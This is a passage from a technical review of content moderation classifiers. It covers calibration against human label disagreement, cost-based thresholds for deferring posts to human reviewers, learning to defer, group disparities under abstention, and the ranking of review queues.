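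But much of the advantage of native confidence was a coincidence. When misses are weighted this heavily, the best policy is to remove a comment once about 17% of raters would call it toxic. Native confidence is lowest at a raw score of 0.5, which corresponds to only about 24% of raters because the model is so overconfident. The comments with the lowest native confidence therefore happened to lie near the 17% threshold. Weighting the errors differently or recalibrating the model could change that.

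The audit covers one product, and its sample contains more contested comments than normal traffic by design. The spread's advantage varied widely. On 435 comments that several models scored, System One's AUROC was 0.56 for native confidence and 0.61 for the spread. Perspective, a specialised toxicity classifier from Google, where Yadav works, did better with native confidence (0.75) than with the spread (0.68), though its developers had trained it on Civil Comments. On 7,599 comments from a hate speech dataset, the spread's AUROC fell to 0.52. Yadav also compared System One's accuracy with that of 14 frontier models, the most capable general models available, and found no statistically significant difference from 13 of them. That comparison used only 56 comments, far too few to show that the models are equally good, and it didn't test whether the frontier models' confidence tracks disagreement.

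Wawer and Chudziak had more success on 1,000 items from the same hate speech dataset. They ran five copies of one language model with different instructions, such as to prioritise preventing harm or protecting free expression, and compared both the verdicts and the written reasons. Combining the two gave an AUROC of 0.72 for finding the items that most divided human annotators, compared with 0.61 for a single copy's stated confidence. When all five copies had the same instructions, the combined method did no better than measuring only how much the reasons differed.

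Human disagreement was highest on the 127 items where the copies gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. Wawer and Chudziak treat this pattern as a possible sign of conflicting values, but admit it can't establish the cause. One of the 127 items was "These people have completely lost touch with reality and are destroying everything we built." The copies may have weighed political speech against harm differently, or they may have reached different verdicts because the item doesn't say who "these people" are.

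### Matching the spread of human labels

A classifier can also be used to predict how people's judgments will split. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 Instagram comments that at least three of five annotators had judged to be cyberbullying. The annotators rated severity as mild, moderate or severe, and all five chose the same level for only 4.1% of the comments.

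The five strongest of the eleven systems agreed with the majority label about equally well, with macro-F1 scores, which give each severity level equal weight, between 0.68 and 0.70. Two of these systems were identical except that one was trained on majority labels and the other on the annotators' actual split. The second matched that split much better, with a Brier score of 0.155 compared with 0.294 for the first. The Brier score here is the sum of squared differences between the predicted and actual shares for each level. If three annotators choose "moderate" and two choose "severe", a model that assigns all its probability to "moderate" scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32, and a model that predicts the split exactly scores zero.

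Bisharat and colleagues then measured how far they could improve the model trained on majority labels without retraining it. Five annotators are a small sample, so even a model that exactly predicted the whole population's views would score about 0.069. The last column shows the share of the gap between 0.294 and 0.069 that each step closes.

| Treatment | Brier score | Possible improvement achieved |
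|---|---|---|
| None | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| 12-parameter correction fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Same correction fitted to the annotators' splits | 0.144 | 67% |
| Retraining on the splits, plus the correction | 0.137 | 70% |

Retraining added only three percentage points. Fitting the correction to one label per comment gave a Brier score of 0.146, nearly as good as fitting it to all five. Tao and colleagues found much the same for images.

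The model's uncertainty was only slightly better than chance at identifying contested comments, with an AUROC of 0.54, and it stayed close to chance after calibration. As in Yadav's audit, confidence was more useful for finding errors. When people took over the 30% of comments with the lowest confidence, the model labeled 77.0% of the rest correctly, judged by the majority label. When people instead took over the comments that annotators disagreed about most, the figure was 75.0%.

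The title of Dogah (2026), *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, seems to contradict these results. Dogah tested three image classifiers on one dataset and three language models on two parts of ChaosNLI, and for each of the nine combinations compared a temperature fitted to single labels with one fitted to the split among human labels. The temperature fitted to single labels gave a worse Brier score every time, by 0.002 to 0.134. The average gap was 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language.

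The gap found on language data is probably larger than the gap to expect in moderation. Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different items, and ChaosNLI contains only items chosen because people disagreed about them, so part of the gap may come from the harder items. The largest gap also came from a model that was right only half the time. None of the data came from moderation, and the largest model had 340 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Still, Tao and colleagues fitted both kinds of temperature on the same ChaosNLI items and also found a clear difference, with an ECE of 10.6% against 3.2% for one model.

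The two studies mostly agree. Both found that a temperature fitted to majority labels leaves the model too confident on contested items, and that developers can correct much of this overconfidence after training. On the Instagram comments, a temperature fitted to the splits gave a Brier score of 0.161 instead of 0.182. The difference of 0.021 lies between Dogah's averages for images and language. The studies differ on whether the splits always help. When Bisharat and colleagues repeated their test on a dataset of irony and another of abuse towards chatbots, the correction fitted to the splits was no better than a temperature fitted to majority labels. A platform would have to test both methods on its own content.

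### What contested posts call for

Retraining can teach a classifier to predict how reviewers will split, but it can't settle which side the platform should take. That requires a clearer rule, for instance one stating whether members of a group may use a reclaimed slur about themselves. The platform then needs new labels made under that rule, since the old ones reflect the earlier ambiguity. Written rules don't remove all disagreement, though. The Instagram annotators had written definitions with an example for each severity level, and they still rarely agreed unanimously. In 69% of conflicting pairs, the labels were only one level apart, so merging levels that lead to the same action would remove some disagreement without changing what the platform does.

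Where the rule is still contested, having several reviewers vote makes the decision depend less on who happens to see a post. If 30% of reviewers would remove a post, one randomly chosen reviewer will remove it 30% of the time, a majority of three will remove it 22% of the time, and a majority of five 16%. But the result still depends on who is on the panel. In the irony dataset, the majority of men and the majority of women gave different answers on 26% of items. Bisharat and colleagues found that training on the splits helped the model match both groups' judgments, but did not narrow the gap in how well it matched them.

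A softer action, such as showing a post to fewer people or adding a warning, reduces the harm of a wrong decision in either direction. It suits a borderline joke better than a possible threat of violence, where the platform may need to act even though its reviewers disagree.

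## When the classifier should decline to decide

Sending a post to a human reviewer takes up the reviewer's time and delays the decision, so abstaining makes sense only when the classifier's mistakes would do more harm than the review and delay. The standard rule for weighing errors against abstentions goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems.

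### The cost rule

Let p be a calibrated violation score, m the cost of a miss, f the cost of a false alarm and r the cost of a review. If reviewers are always right, the three possible actions have these expected costs:

- leaving the post up: p × m
- removing it: (1 − p) × f
- sending it to a person: r

The system should take the action with the lowest expected loss. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rules, and let m, f and r be the losses from a miss, a false alarm and a review. Leaving the post up is better than review when p is below r/m, and removing it is better than review when p is above 1 − r/f. If the loss is 5 for a miss, 10 for a false alarm and 1 for a review, the system should leave up posts that score below 0.20, remove those that score above 0.90 and send the rest to human reviewers.

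Without reviewers, there is a single threshold, the score at which leaving a post up and removing it have the same expected cost. Setting 5p equal to 10(1 − p) gives p = 0.67. The expected cost of the better decision is highest at this score, where it is 3.33. Review is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than 3.33, or in general less than mf/(m + f). As the cost of a review rises towards that limit, the two thresholds move closer together until they meet at 0.67.

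In the toy stream, the system would leave up the 9,000 posts that score 0.01, remove the 300 that score 0.95 and send the 700 that score 0.30 to human reviewers. The total loss would be 1,300: 450 for the 90 violations left up, 150 for the 15 false alarms and 700 for the reviews. Without review, the total would be 1,650, because the 210 violations among the 700 posts would also stay up.

If both kinds of mistake carry a penalty of 1 and a review carries a penalty of r, the system should review every post whose score lies between r and 1 − r. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a review penalty of 0.2, where the upper threshold is 0.80. The decision is then the same whether a post's true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The scores only need to be accurate enough to put each post on the correct side of each threshold.

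### Different harms need different thresholds

Missing a death threat is worse than missing an advertisement, and wrongly removing political criticism is worse than wrongly removing a coupon code. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a review cost that can differ for each item, so a long video could have a higher cost because it takes longer to check. The costs in the next table are invented, and the review cost is always 1.

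| Type of content | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Leave below | Remove above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy example | 5 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Threat of violence | 50 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Insult in a political argument | 5 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Spam | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Spam has only one threshold because neither mistake costs enough to justify a review. If a missed threat cost 200, the lower threshold would be 0.005, and all 9,000 of the lowest-scoring posts would go to reviewers and could easily overwhelm them.

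The formulas also work in reverse, so anyone who sets two thresholds is implicitly deciding how bad a miss and a false alarm are compared with a review. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues built their hate speech pipeline around limits on error rates, not around how bad each mistake is. But if its scores are calibrated, its thresholds of 0.031 and 0.80 are the best choice only if a miss is about 32 times as bad as a review and a false alarm is 5 times as bad.

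The rule can fail badly when scores are not calibrated. In the version of the toy stream where only 60% of the 300 flagged posts are violations, the posts still score 0.95, so the system removes them all. It calculates an expected loss of 0.5 per post, but the true average is 4. Leaving the posts up would have given an average loss of 3, and reviewing them a loss of 1.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which never happens in practice. An operator can instead test pairs of thresholds on labelled items and choose the pair with the lowest total cost. This works even with badly calibrated scores, as long as items with higher scores are more likely to be violations. The operator must repeat the search whenever the costs change, whereas with calibrated scores they only need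 to recalculate the thresholds.

### Risk and coverage

Someone who can't quantify the harm of mistakes can still look at how the error rate changes as the classifier decides more or fewer items. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this with a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate on the decided items (selective risk) against the share of items decided (coverage). To draw it, one sorts the items by decision confidence and calculates the error rate for the most confident 10%, 20% and so on.

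In the toy stream, selective risk stays at 1.0% until the classifier has decided 90% of the posts, and reaches 1.1% at 93%. The remaining 7% have a decision confidence of only 0.70, so the risk rises to 3.15% at full coverage. Abstaining on just those posts gives nearly all the benefit of abstention.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways of choosing a point on the curve. An operator can set a maximum risk and decide as many items as possible. With a 2% limit, the classifier could decide 95.9% of the toy stream. Or the operator can fix the coverage and accept the resulting risk. For example, if reviewers can check only 500 posts a day, the risk in the toy stream is 1.7%.

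The curve can compare classifiers on the same items and show whether a classifier's confidence helps to find its mistakes, as it did for all six general-purpose models in Hu's benchmark. But it usually counts misses and false alarms equally. With the toy costs, a post that scores 0.15 should stay up, because leaving it has an expected cost of 0.75. A post that scores 0.85 should go to a person, because removing it has an expected cost of 1.50. At a threshold of 0.5, the decision confidence is 0.85 for both posts, so a system that abstains below a single confidence level has to treat them the same way.

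### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold can also look good on a labelled sample by luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* addresses this with a method in which the operator sets a target risk and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, and an algorithm searches for the threshold with the highest coverage that meets both conditions.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a version that uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the classifier decides n labelled items and gets k of them wrong, the bound is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The bound is the error rate at which the probability of k or fewer mistakes is δ. The operator uses a threshold only if the bound is below the target.

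With δ at 5%, five mistakes in 500 decisions give a bound of about 2.1%, and 20 mistakes in 2,000 give a bound just under 1.5%, although the measured error rate is 1% in both cases. To guarantee a risk of at most 1%, the operator needs at least 299 labelled decisions, even if none of them is a mistake. An operator who tries many thresholds on the same sample needs a stricter bound, since one of the thresholds may pass by chance.

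Conformal risk control limits the average risk instead. As *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains, it applies to bounded losses that only ever move in one direction as the threshold changes. One such loss is the share of all items that the classifier decides wrongly, which can't grow when the classifier abstains more often. With n labelled items, including those on which the classifier abstains, and k wrong decisions, a threshold is acceptable if

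(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

With a 1% target and 1,000 items, that allows nine mistakes. Selective risk needs different treatment because it can rise when the classifier abstains more. If the classifier gives up many correct decisions and few wrong ones, the error rate among the remaining decisions goes up.

These guarantees depend on *exchangeability*, meaning that labelled and future items behave like random draws from the same pool. A new scam or a change in the rules breaks this assumption. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its thresholds on held-out data, but states that it offers no guarantee if the data change.

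Accuracy can fall sharply even when the new data is similar to the training data. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, trained three hate speech classifiers on one collection of tweets and tested them on another from a similar source. Accuracy fell from about 85% to between 62% and 64%. With the same penalties for mistakes and delays in both tests, the best policy sent 20% to 32% of tweets from the first collection to people, but at least 98% of those from the second. A threshold chosen on the first collection would have let through far too many mistakes on the second.

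Low confidence also doesn't reliably reveal unfamiliar content. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejecting an item because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is novel. A classifier that has never seen a certain scam may confidently score it 0.01, so catching it requires a separate check of how closely the item resembles the training data. Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is about the error rate over many items. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) notes that it provides no assurance about any particular prediction.

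### Taking the reviewer's mistakes into account

The toy example has so far assumed that reviewers are always right. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a more general cost of deferral that adds the cost of the expert's mistakes to a fixed cost of consulting the expert. Suppose the reviewers in the toy example misjudge 10% of violating posts and 10% of permitted ones. Reviewing a post that scores 0.30 then costs 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.85. Leaving it up costs only 1.50, so the system should no longer send it to a person. The range of scores worth reviewing shrinks from 0.20–0.90 to 0.36–0.84.

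Reviewers also judge some posts better than others. If they understand one language well and another badly, no single pair of thresholds suits both. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training the classifier together with its deferral rule, an approach called *learning to defer*. The training loss counts the classifier's mistake if the classifier decides and the human's mistake if it defers. The system can therefore learn to decide an uncertain case itself when the human would probably get it wrong. Chow's fixed penalty for review is the special case in which the human is equally reliable on every item.

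Madras and colleagues tested this on predictions of whether defendants would reoffend and on health records, using simulated human decision-makers. One simulated human had information that the classifier lacked, but the researchers made it unreliable for one group by flipping 30% of its decisions there. The system that learned to defer sent fewer cases from this group to the simulated human. It was more accurate at every deferral rate than a system trained with a fixed penalty for each review, and the best versions also beat both the classifier and the simulated human alone.

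Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that, if all mistakes cost the same and asking is free, the system should defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Their method adds one extra output to the classifier, for "defer". For each training item, the loss is

−log(probability of the true label) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(probability of "defer").

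The second term rewards deferring only on items the expert got right. The classifier and the deferral rule share one network, which helps when data are scarce. In one test with 2,000 training images, the combined system was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a method that trained one model of the classifier's reliability and another of the expert's.

The advantage nearly disappeared on moderation data. Mozannar and Sontag used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, with a simulated expert who was less accurate on tweets in African-American English. Their system reached 92.9% accuracy and the separate models 92.4%, while a system given the expert's error rates in advance reached 93.2%. A platform may therefore get most of the benefit by measuring how often its reviewers are right on each kind of post. It also needs those measurements for learned deferral,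 and must repeat them when the review team changes.

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) contrasts these systems, in which either the machine or the person decides, with human oversight, in which the person sees the machine's verdict and can overrule it. Seeing the verdict may influence reviewers, so their error rate under one arrangement may not hold under the other.

### A second model that predicts mistakes

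A platform can also leave the main classifier unchanged and add a second model that predicts its mistakes. Bachar and colleagues, mostly from the advertising technology company Zefr, tested such a model on OpenAI's moderation dataset of 1,680 English texts and on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. They compared it with three simple measures of the language model's uncertainty: the probability of the most likely answer, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, and the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over several answers.

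On the texts, the second model was much better at finding mistakes. It scored a random correct verdict from GPT-4o-mini above a random wrong one 93.5% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the best simple measure. On the videos, it ranked GPT-4o-mini's verdicts better than the simple measures did, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the figure fell from 75% to 68%. Removing the token probabilities from the second model's inputs usually worsened the results most, while removing the language model's stated confidence raised costs by about 5% to 15%. Asking the language model to reason step by step made it more confident and worsened calibration, so the researchers left that out.

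The paper reports that, for GPT-4o-mini on the texts, using the second model instead of the best simple measure cut the cost from $132 to $38. Always trusting the language model, with no review, cost $127, which was less than the cost with the simple measure.

However, the formula behind these figures counts each caught mistake twice, because it leaves out the mistake's cost and then also subtracts that cost from the total. The reported F1 scores let us calculate how many of the 150 wrong verdicts, out of roughly 900 in total, each method caught. The last column of the table counts each mistake once, using the paper's cost ratio of 1 for an uncaught mistake to 0.64 for a review.

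| Method | Verdicts sent to people | Wrong verdicts caught | Wrong verdicts missed | Reported cost | Cost counting each mistake once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust | 0 | 0 | 150 | $127 | 150 |
| Best simple measure | 331 | 117 | 33 | $132 | 245 |
| Second model | 148 | 105 | 45 | $38 | 140 |

The second model still does much better than the simple measure, because it catches nearly as many mistakes with fewer than half the reviews. But it saves only about 7% compared with always trusting the language model. By the same calculation, using the second model is more expensive than always trusting the language model for most of the other six language models tested on the texts.

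This is mainly because reviews are expensive in this example. If a review costs 0.64 of a mistake, sending verdicts to people is worthwhile only when at least 64% of those verdicts are wrong. The share that were wrong was 71% with the second model but only 35% with the simple measure. If a review cost 0.2 of a mistake, the totals would be 150 for always trusting the verdict, 99 for the simple measure and 75 for the second model. The double counting also encourages too many reviews. With calibrated predictions and the paper's costs, the best policy is to send a verdict to a person only if its chance of being right is below 36%, but the paper's formula would put the cutoff at 68%.

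The second model has a practical advantage that these totals don't include. When the language model outputs "inconclusive", the platform can send cases that lack evidence to a senior reviewer and cases where the policy is unclear to the people who write the rules. But the method needs labelled examples of the language model's mistakes. Bachar and colleagues trained on about 800 videos and 3,500 text items. They also assumed that every mistake is equally serious, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

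### Unequal benefits for different groups

Abstention can raise accuracy overall while lowering it for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this on five datasets, including one of 448,000 online comments labelled for toxicity. They divided the comments into four groups, by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Christianity. As the classifier abstained more often, its average accuracy rose, but its accuracy on the worst-performing group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. On a dataset of celebrity photos, accuracy on the worst-performing group fell steadily.

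The cause is mistakes made with high confidence. Suppose a classifier handles 900 posts in a common dialect and 100 in a rare one, and abstains whenever its confidence is low.

| Dialect | Confident decisions | Wrong | Unconfident decisions | Wrong | Accuracy on all posts | Accuracy after abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 700 | 7 | 200 | 60 | 92.6% | 99.0% |
| Rare | 40 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 40.0% | 25.0% |
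| Both | 740 | 37 | 260 | 90 | 87.3% | 95.0% |

An operator who looked only at the last row would think abstention was working well. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions of confidence, abstention lowers accuracy in any group where the classifier is wrong more than half the time. Groups that start above 50% accuracy can also fall further behind other groups. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, abstaining on half the items raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

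These figures count only the posts that the classifier decides. If reviewers correctly judge all the others, the number of mistakes in the rare dialect falls from 60 to 30, so abstention helps its users. The error rate for their posts is still much higher than for everyone else's, and the benefit depends on having reviewers who understand the dialect.

Mozannar and Sontag found that adding a reviewer can widen the gap in false alarms. Their hate speech classifier alone had a false-alarm rate 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. For a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups of tweets, the gap was 3 points. When the system chose between the classifier and the expert by comparing their confidence, the gap grew to 44.9 points. Learned deferral didn't reduce the gap significantly. A platform can't infer that a combined system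 is fair from separate tests of the classifier and the reviewers.

Jones and colleagues had more success with training that minimises the error on the worst group instead of the average error. Abstention then improved accuracy for the worst group on all five datasets, at a rate similar to the other groups. But this method requires a group label for every training item, and a platform may not have those labels or want to collect them.

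Guaranteed thresholds have the same weakness. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* warns that a guarantee can hold for all items together while the error rate in a minority group is far above the limit. Each group can have its own guarantee, but guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% for a small language community would take at least 299 labelled decisions from that community, the same minimum as for the whole platform.

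### Who decides what a mistake costs

The thresholds depend on how bad each outcome is, and no dataset contains that information. An advertiser, someone whose post was removed and the target of a missed insult would probably all judge the outcomes differently. Lammerts and colleagues tried to measure users' judgments. They showed 160 people tweets and a fictional platform's decisions about them, and asked how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each decision. Half of the participants could answer with any number, so they could give twice the rating to a decision they disliked twice as much.

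After rescaling, the average ratings on this open scale were −28.1 for missed hate speech, −16.7 for a false alarm and −4.8 for a decision the platform withheld until a person could check it. Users therefore rated missed hate speech as worse than a false alarm, which contradicts the conclusion in the paper's discussion that they would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent user punished. Correct decisions got positive ratings, 18.2 for catching hate speech and 36.3 for leaving a harmless tweet alone.

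Using these ratings in the cost rule gives very different thresholds, depending on how one treats the correct decisions.

| What counts | Leave below | Remove above |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes and delays only | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Also correct decisions, if the classifier makes them | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Also correct decisions, whoever makes them | 0.10 | 0.91 |

In the middle row, sending a decision to review is never worthwhile. Lammerts and colleagues got almost the same result when they gave the classifiers credit for correct decisions, with accepting every decision the best policy in five of six tests. But this way of counting unfairly gives reviewers no credit for reaching the same correct decision later. The last row corrects this. It also counts a false alarm as worse than a miss, because users place such a high value on harmless tweets staying up.

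Participants agreed closely about how bad missed hate speech was, but their ratings of withheld decisions agreed less than random ratings would. The survey was also small, and it left out the harm to moderators from seeing hateful content. For these reasons, a platform can't use the survey to decide how much weight to give each outcome.

Uncertainty about costs matters less if many different costs lead to the same decisions. In the toy stream, with a review costing 1, the system should treat every post as before if a miss costs between 3.4 and 100 and a false alarm costs between 1.5 and 20. People who disagree about whether a miss is worse than a false alarm could therefore still agree on what to do with all 10,000 posts. A platform can run the same check on its own scores and debate costs only for the posts whose treatment would change.

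## Human review, its capacity and its mistakes

The cost rule sends a post to a person whenever a review costs less than the likely mistake, and it assumes that a reviewer is available. Suppose content in the toy stream becomes harder to judge, and 1,000 posts a day that would have scored 0.01 now score 0.30. The review band grows from 700 posts a day to 1,700, and average decision confidence across the stream falls from 0.9685 to 0.9395. The platform's reviewers can check only 1,000 posts a day.

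### The 700 posts nobody can check

If the reviewers take the oldest posts first, the backlog grows by 700 a day. After ten days it holds 7,000 posts, and a new post waits a week. By then, most of the people who will ever see it probably already have. If posts stay online while they wait, a platform with a long queue is leaving them up by default, even if nobody chose that policy.

With the costs used before (5 for a miss, 10 for a false alarm and 1 for a review), leaving up a post that scores 0.30 has an expected cost of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and removing it has an expected cost of 0.7 × 10 = 7. For the 700 posts together:

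| Treatment | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 210 | 0 | 1,050 |
| Remove | 0 | 490 | 4,900 |
| Hire enough reviewers | 0 | 0 | 700 |

Leaving the posts up is clearly the better default here, but the best default depends on the type of content. If a post might be a threat of violence and the loss from a miss is 50, the expected loss is 15 for leaving it up and 7 for removing it, so the platform should remove it until someone can review it. An intermediate default is to limit a post's reach. If this prevents 80% of the harm of a miss and does a tenth of the harm of a wrongful removal, the expected loss at 0.30 is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1, the same as the cost of a review.

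The platform must also choose which 1,000 posts the reviewers see. One way is to raise the cost rule's figure for a review until the number of posts sent to review matches capacity. If the 1,700 scores were spread evenly between 0.20 and 0.40, raising the figure from 1 to 1.41 would achieve this. The review band would shrink from 0.20–0.90 to 0.28–0.86, dropping the posts where a review prevents the least harm. The extra 0.41 represents the harm done when one post takes a reviewer away from another.

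A fixed penalty for each human review has the same weakness as a fixed threshold, because neither adjusts as the numbers of posts and reviewers change from hour to hour. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes a rule that accounts for the backlog. The rule estimates the harm a post would do over its lifetime without review, multiplies this by a fixed weight, and adds the post to the queue only if the result exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. With a weight of 400, a post with an estimated harm of 1.5 would join the queue only if fewer than 600 similar posts were waiting, and a post with an estimated harm of 0.5 only if fewer than 200 were.

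Lykouris and Weng prove that the rule's average extra loss, compared with an ideal system with the same reviewers, grows at most with the square root of the time a post stays in circulation. The loss can grow in proportion to that time if the machine alone or people alone make every decision. The proof assumes that reviewers always discover how harmful a post is, and they tested the rule only in simulations.

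An operator can also simulate a change before making it. *QUEST* (2021) describes a simulator of moderation queues that can estimate how many extra posts a new violation-score threshold would send to reviewers and how the system's other measures would change.

### Choosing posts by uncertainty or by score

A platform with too few reviewers to check every post can show them either the posts the classifier is least sure about or the posts with the highest violation scores. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained language models on 200,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites. A simulated reviewer who never made a mistake checked between 0.1% and 20% of the comments.

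Their main measure of how well a system uses its reviewers is *review efficiency*, the share of reviewed items that the classifier had got wrong. It is linked to accuracy by a simple formula:

accuracy with review = accuracy without review + share reviewed × review efficiency.

In the original toy stream, reviewing the 700 least confident decisions has an efficiency of 30%, so accuracy rises from 96.85% to 96.85% + 7% × 30% = 98.95%. If reviewers instead check the 700 posts with the highest scores, they see all 300 flags, of which 15 are wrong, and 400 of the posts at 0.30, where 120 decisions are wrong. Efficiency is 19%, and accuracy rises only to 98.2%.

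Kivlichan and colleagues also found that choosing comments for review by uncertainty was better than choosing by score, raising review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points in some tests. The whole system improved much less because reviewers saw so few of the comments. Its probability of ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one rose by about 0.01. When reviewers could check many comments, choosing by score eventually became more efficient, which the paper attributes to the models making more false alarms than misses.

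More recent methods can find mistakes more efficiently. Bachar and colleagues trained a second model to predict mistakes, and by this measure it was about twice as efficient on texts as the best simple measure of uncertainty. But mistakes were common in that test, and both methods would be less efficient on a stream where mistakes are rare.

Reviewers should prioritize uncertain posts only if the system acts on its confident decisions without a person. Suppose a platform never removes anything without a reviewer's approval. A post that scores 0.95 then stays up until someone checks it, at an expected cost of 4.75, compared with 1.5 for a post at 0.30, so reviewers should start with the highest scores. In general, the value of a review is the expected cost of what would happen without it, minus the cost of the review, so ranking a queue well requires knowing what happens to posts that aren't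 reviewed. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest reviewing a mix of high-scoring and uncertain posts when removal needs a moderator's approval.

### When more review stops helping

Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, looked for the point at which reviewers should stop. They used three classifiers on three collections of English texts: Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, film reviews and newsgroup messages. They simulated human review by replacing the classifier's labels with the correct ones, starting with the least confident decisions.

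On the Wikipedia comments, the strongest classifier's F1 score rose from 94.1% to 99.4% after review of 23.9% of the comments. A weaker classifier's score rose from 90.6% to 98.1%, but only after review of 31.6% of the comments. Across all the tests, the recommended point to stop reviewing came after about a quarter to a third of the items.

The stopping point is where the accuracy curve is furthest above the straight line that random review would produce. At that point, the next item in the queue is no more likely to be wrong than an item picked at random from the whole set. This rule ignores the costs of mistakes and reviews. In the original toy stream, a random decision is wrong 3.15% of the time and a flag at 0.95 is wrong 5% of the time, so under this rule people would check all 300 flags as well as the 700 posts at 0.30. But checking a flag costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of 0.5.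 The worse the classifier, the more likely an item must be wrong before the rule sends it to review. If a classifier were wrong about 40% of all items, reviewers would stop even though the next item had a 39% chance of being wrong.

The largest platforms cannot have people review a quarter of all posts. Lykouris and Weng cite 2023 figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. A quarter of those posts would be a million per reviewer per month. In late 2021, Meta's reviewers checked a little over 2 million items a day, roughly one in a thousand of the 2023 volume.

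### How Meta ranks its queue

When reviewers can see so few posts, a small improvement in the ranking matters a lot. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta ranked its queue. The company had many risk models, each detecting a different kind of violation, and a score of 0.8 from one did not mean the same as 0.8 from another. At first, Meta gave each kind of violation a fixed share of the reviewers. Later it used a single model for all violations, which was more accurate overall but less precise than the specialised models on some types.

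The 2022 system puts the scores from all the specialised models on one scale. It divides each model's scores into ranges and compares each range with the severity that reviewers found. Suppose that posts the hate speech model scores at about 0.8 have an average severity of 0.2, and posts the nudity model scores at about 0.6 have an average severity of 0.5. A post with both scores gets a predicted severity of 0.5, the higher of the two corrected values, even though the hate speech model gave the higher raw score. The system updates these corrections every five minutes and gives recent reviews more weight.

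Reviewers only label the posts they are shown, so if a model's posts never reached the front of the queue, there would be no way to tell whether the model was useful. The system therefore adds a bonus to predicted severities based on few reviews. This is a standard technique for *bandit* problems, in which a system must keep trying uncertain options while mostly using the best one found so far. When abusers began posting particular emojis at Black footballers after the 2021 European Championship final, Meta could add a simple model for those emojis and use the reviews to set its weight.

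Meta tested the system against the single model for twelve days in August 2021, with about 960,000 reviews under the new ranking and 1.18 million under the old one. With the same number of reviewers, the new ranking increased "integrity value", which combines the severity of the violations found with the views they were expected to get, by 13%. The old system would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year, or roughly 390 full-time reviewers, to match it. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true benefit could be very small. Integrity value is also Meta's own measure, and it depends partly on a forecast of views.

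*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, deals with forecasts of views. Two of its authors work at Meta. It describes three rankings that platforms use: the probability of a violation, that probability multiplied by recent views, and that probability multiplied by all expected future views. None of these rankings accounts for the possible benefit of waiting to see whether a post becomes popular.

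In the paper's example, one text and one video arrive in each period, and a reviewer can check one post per period. An unchecked text causes 2 units of harm in each of five periods. An unchecked video causes 3 units in its first period, then is equally likely to stop spreading or to cause 6 units in each of the next four. Ranking by current harm or by expected future harm puts the new video first, so the reviewer never checks a text, and the average harm is 10 units per period. If the reviewer instead waits to see which videos spread, checks those, and spends the remaining time on new texts, the average falls to 8.

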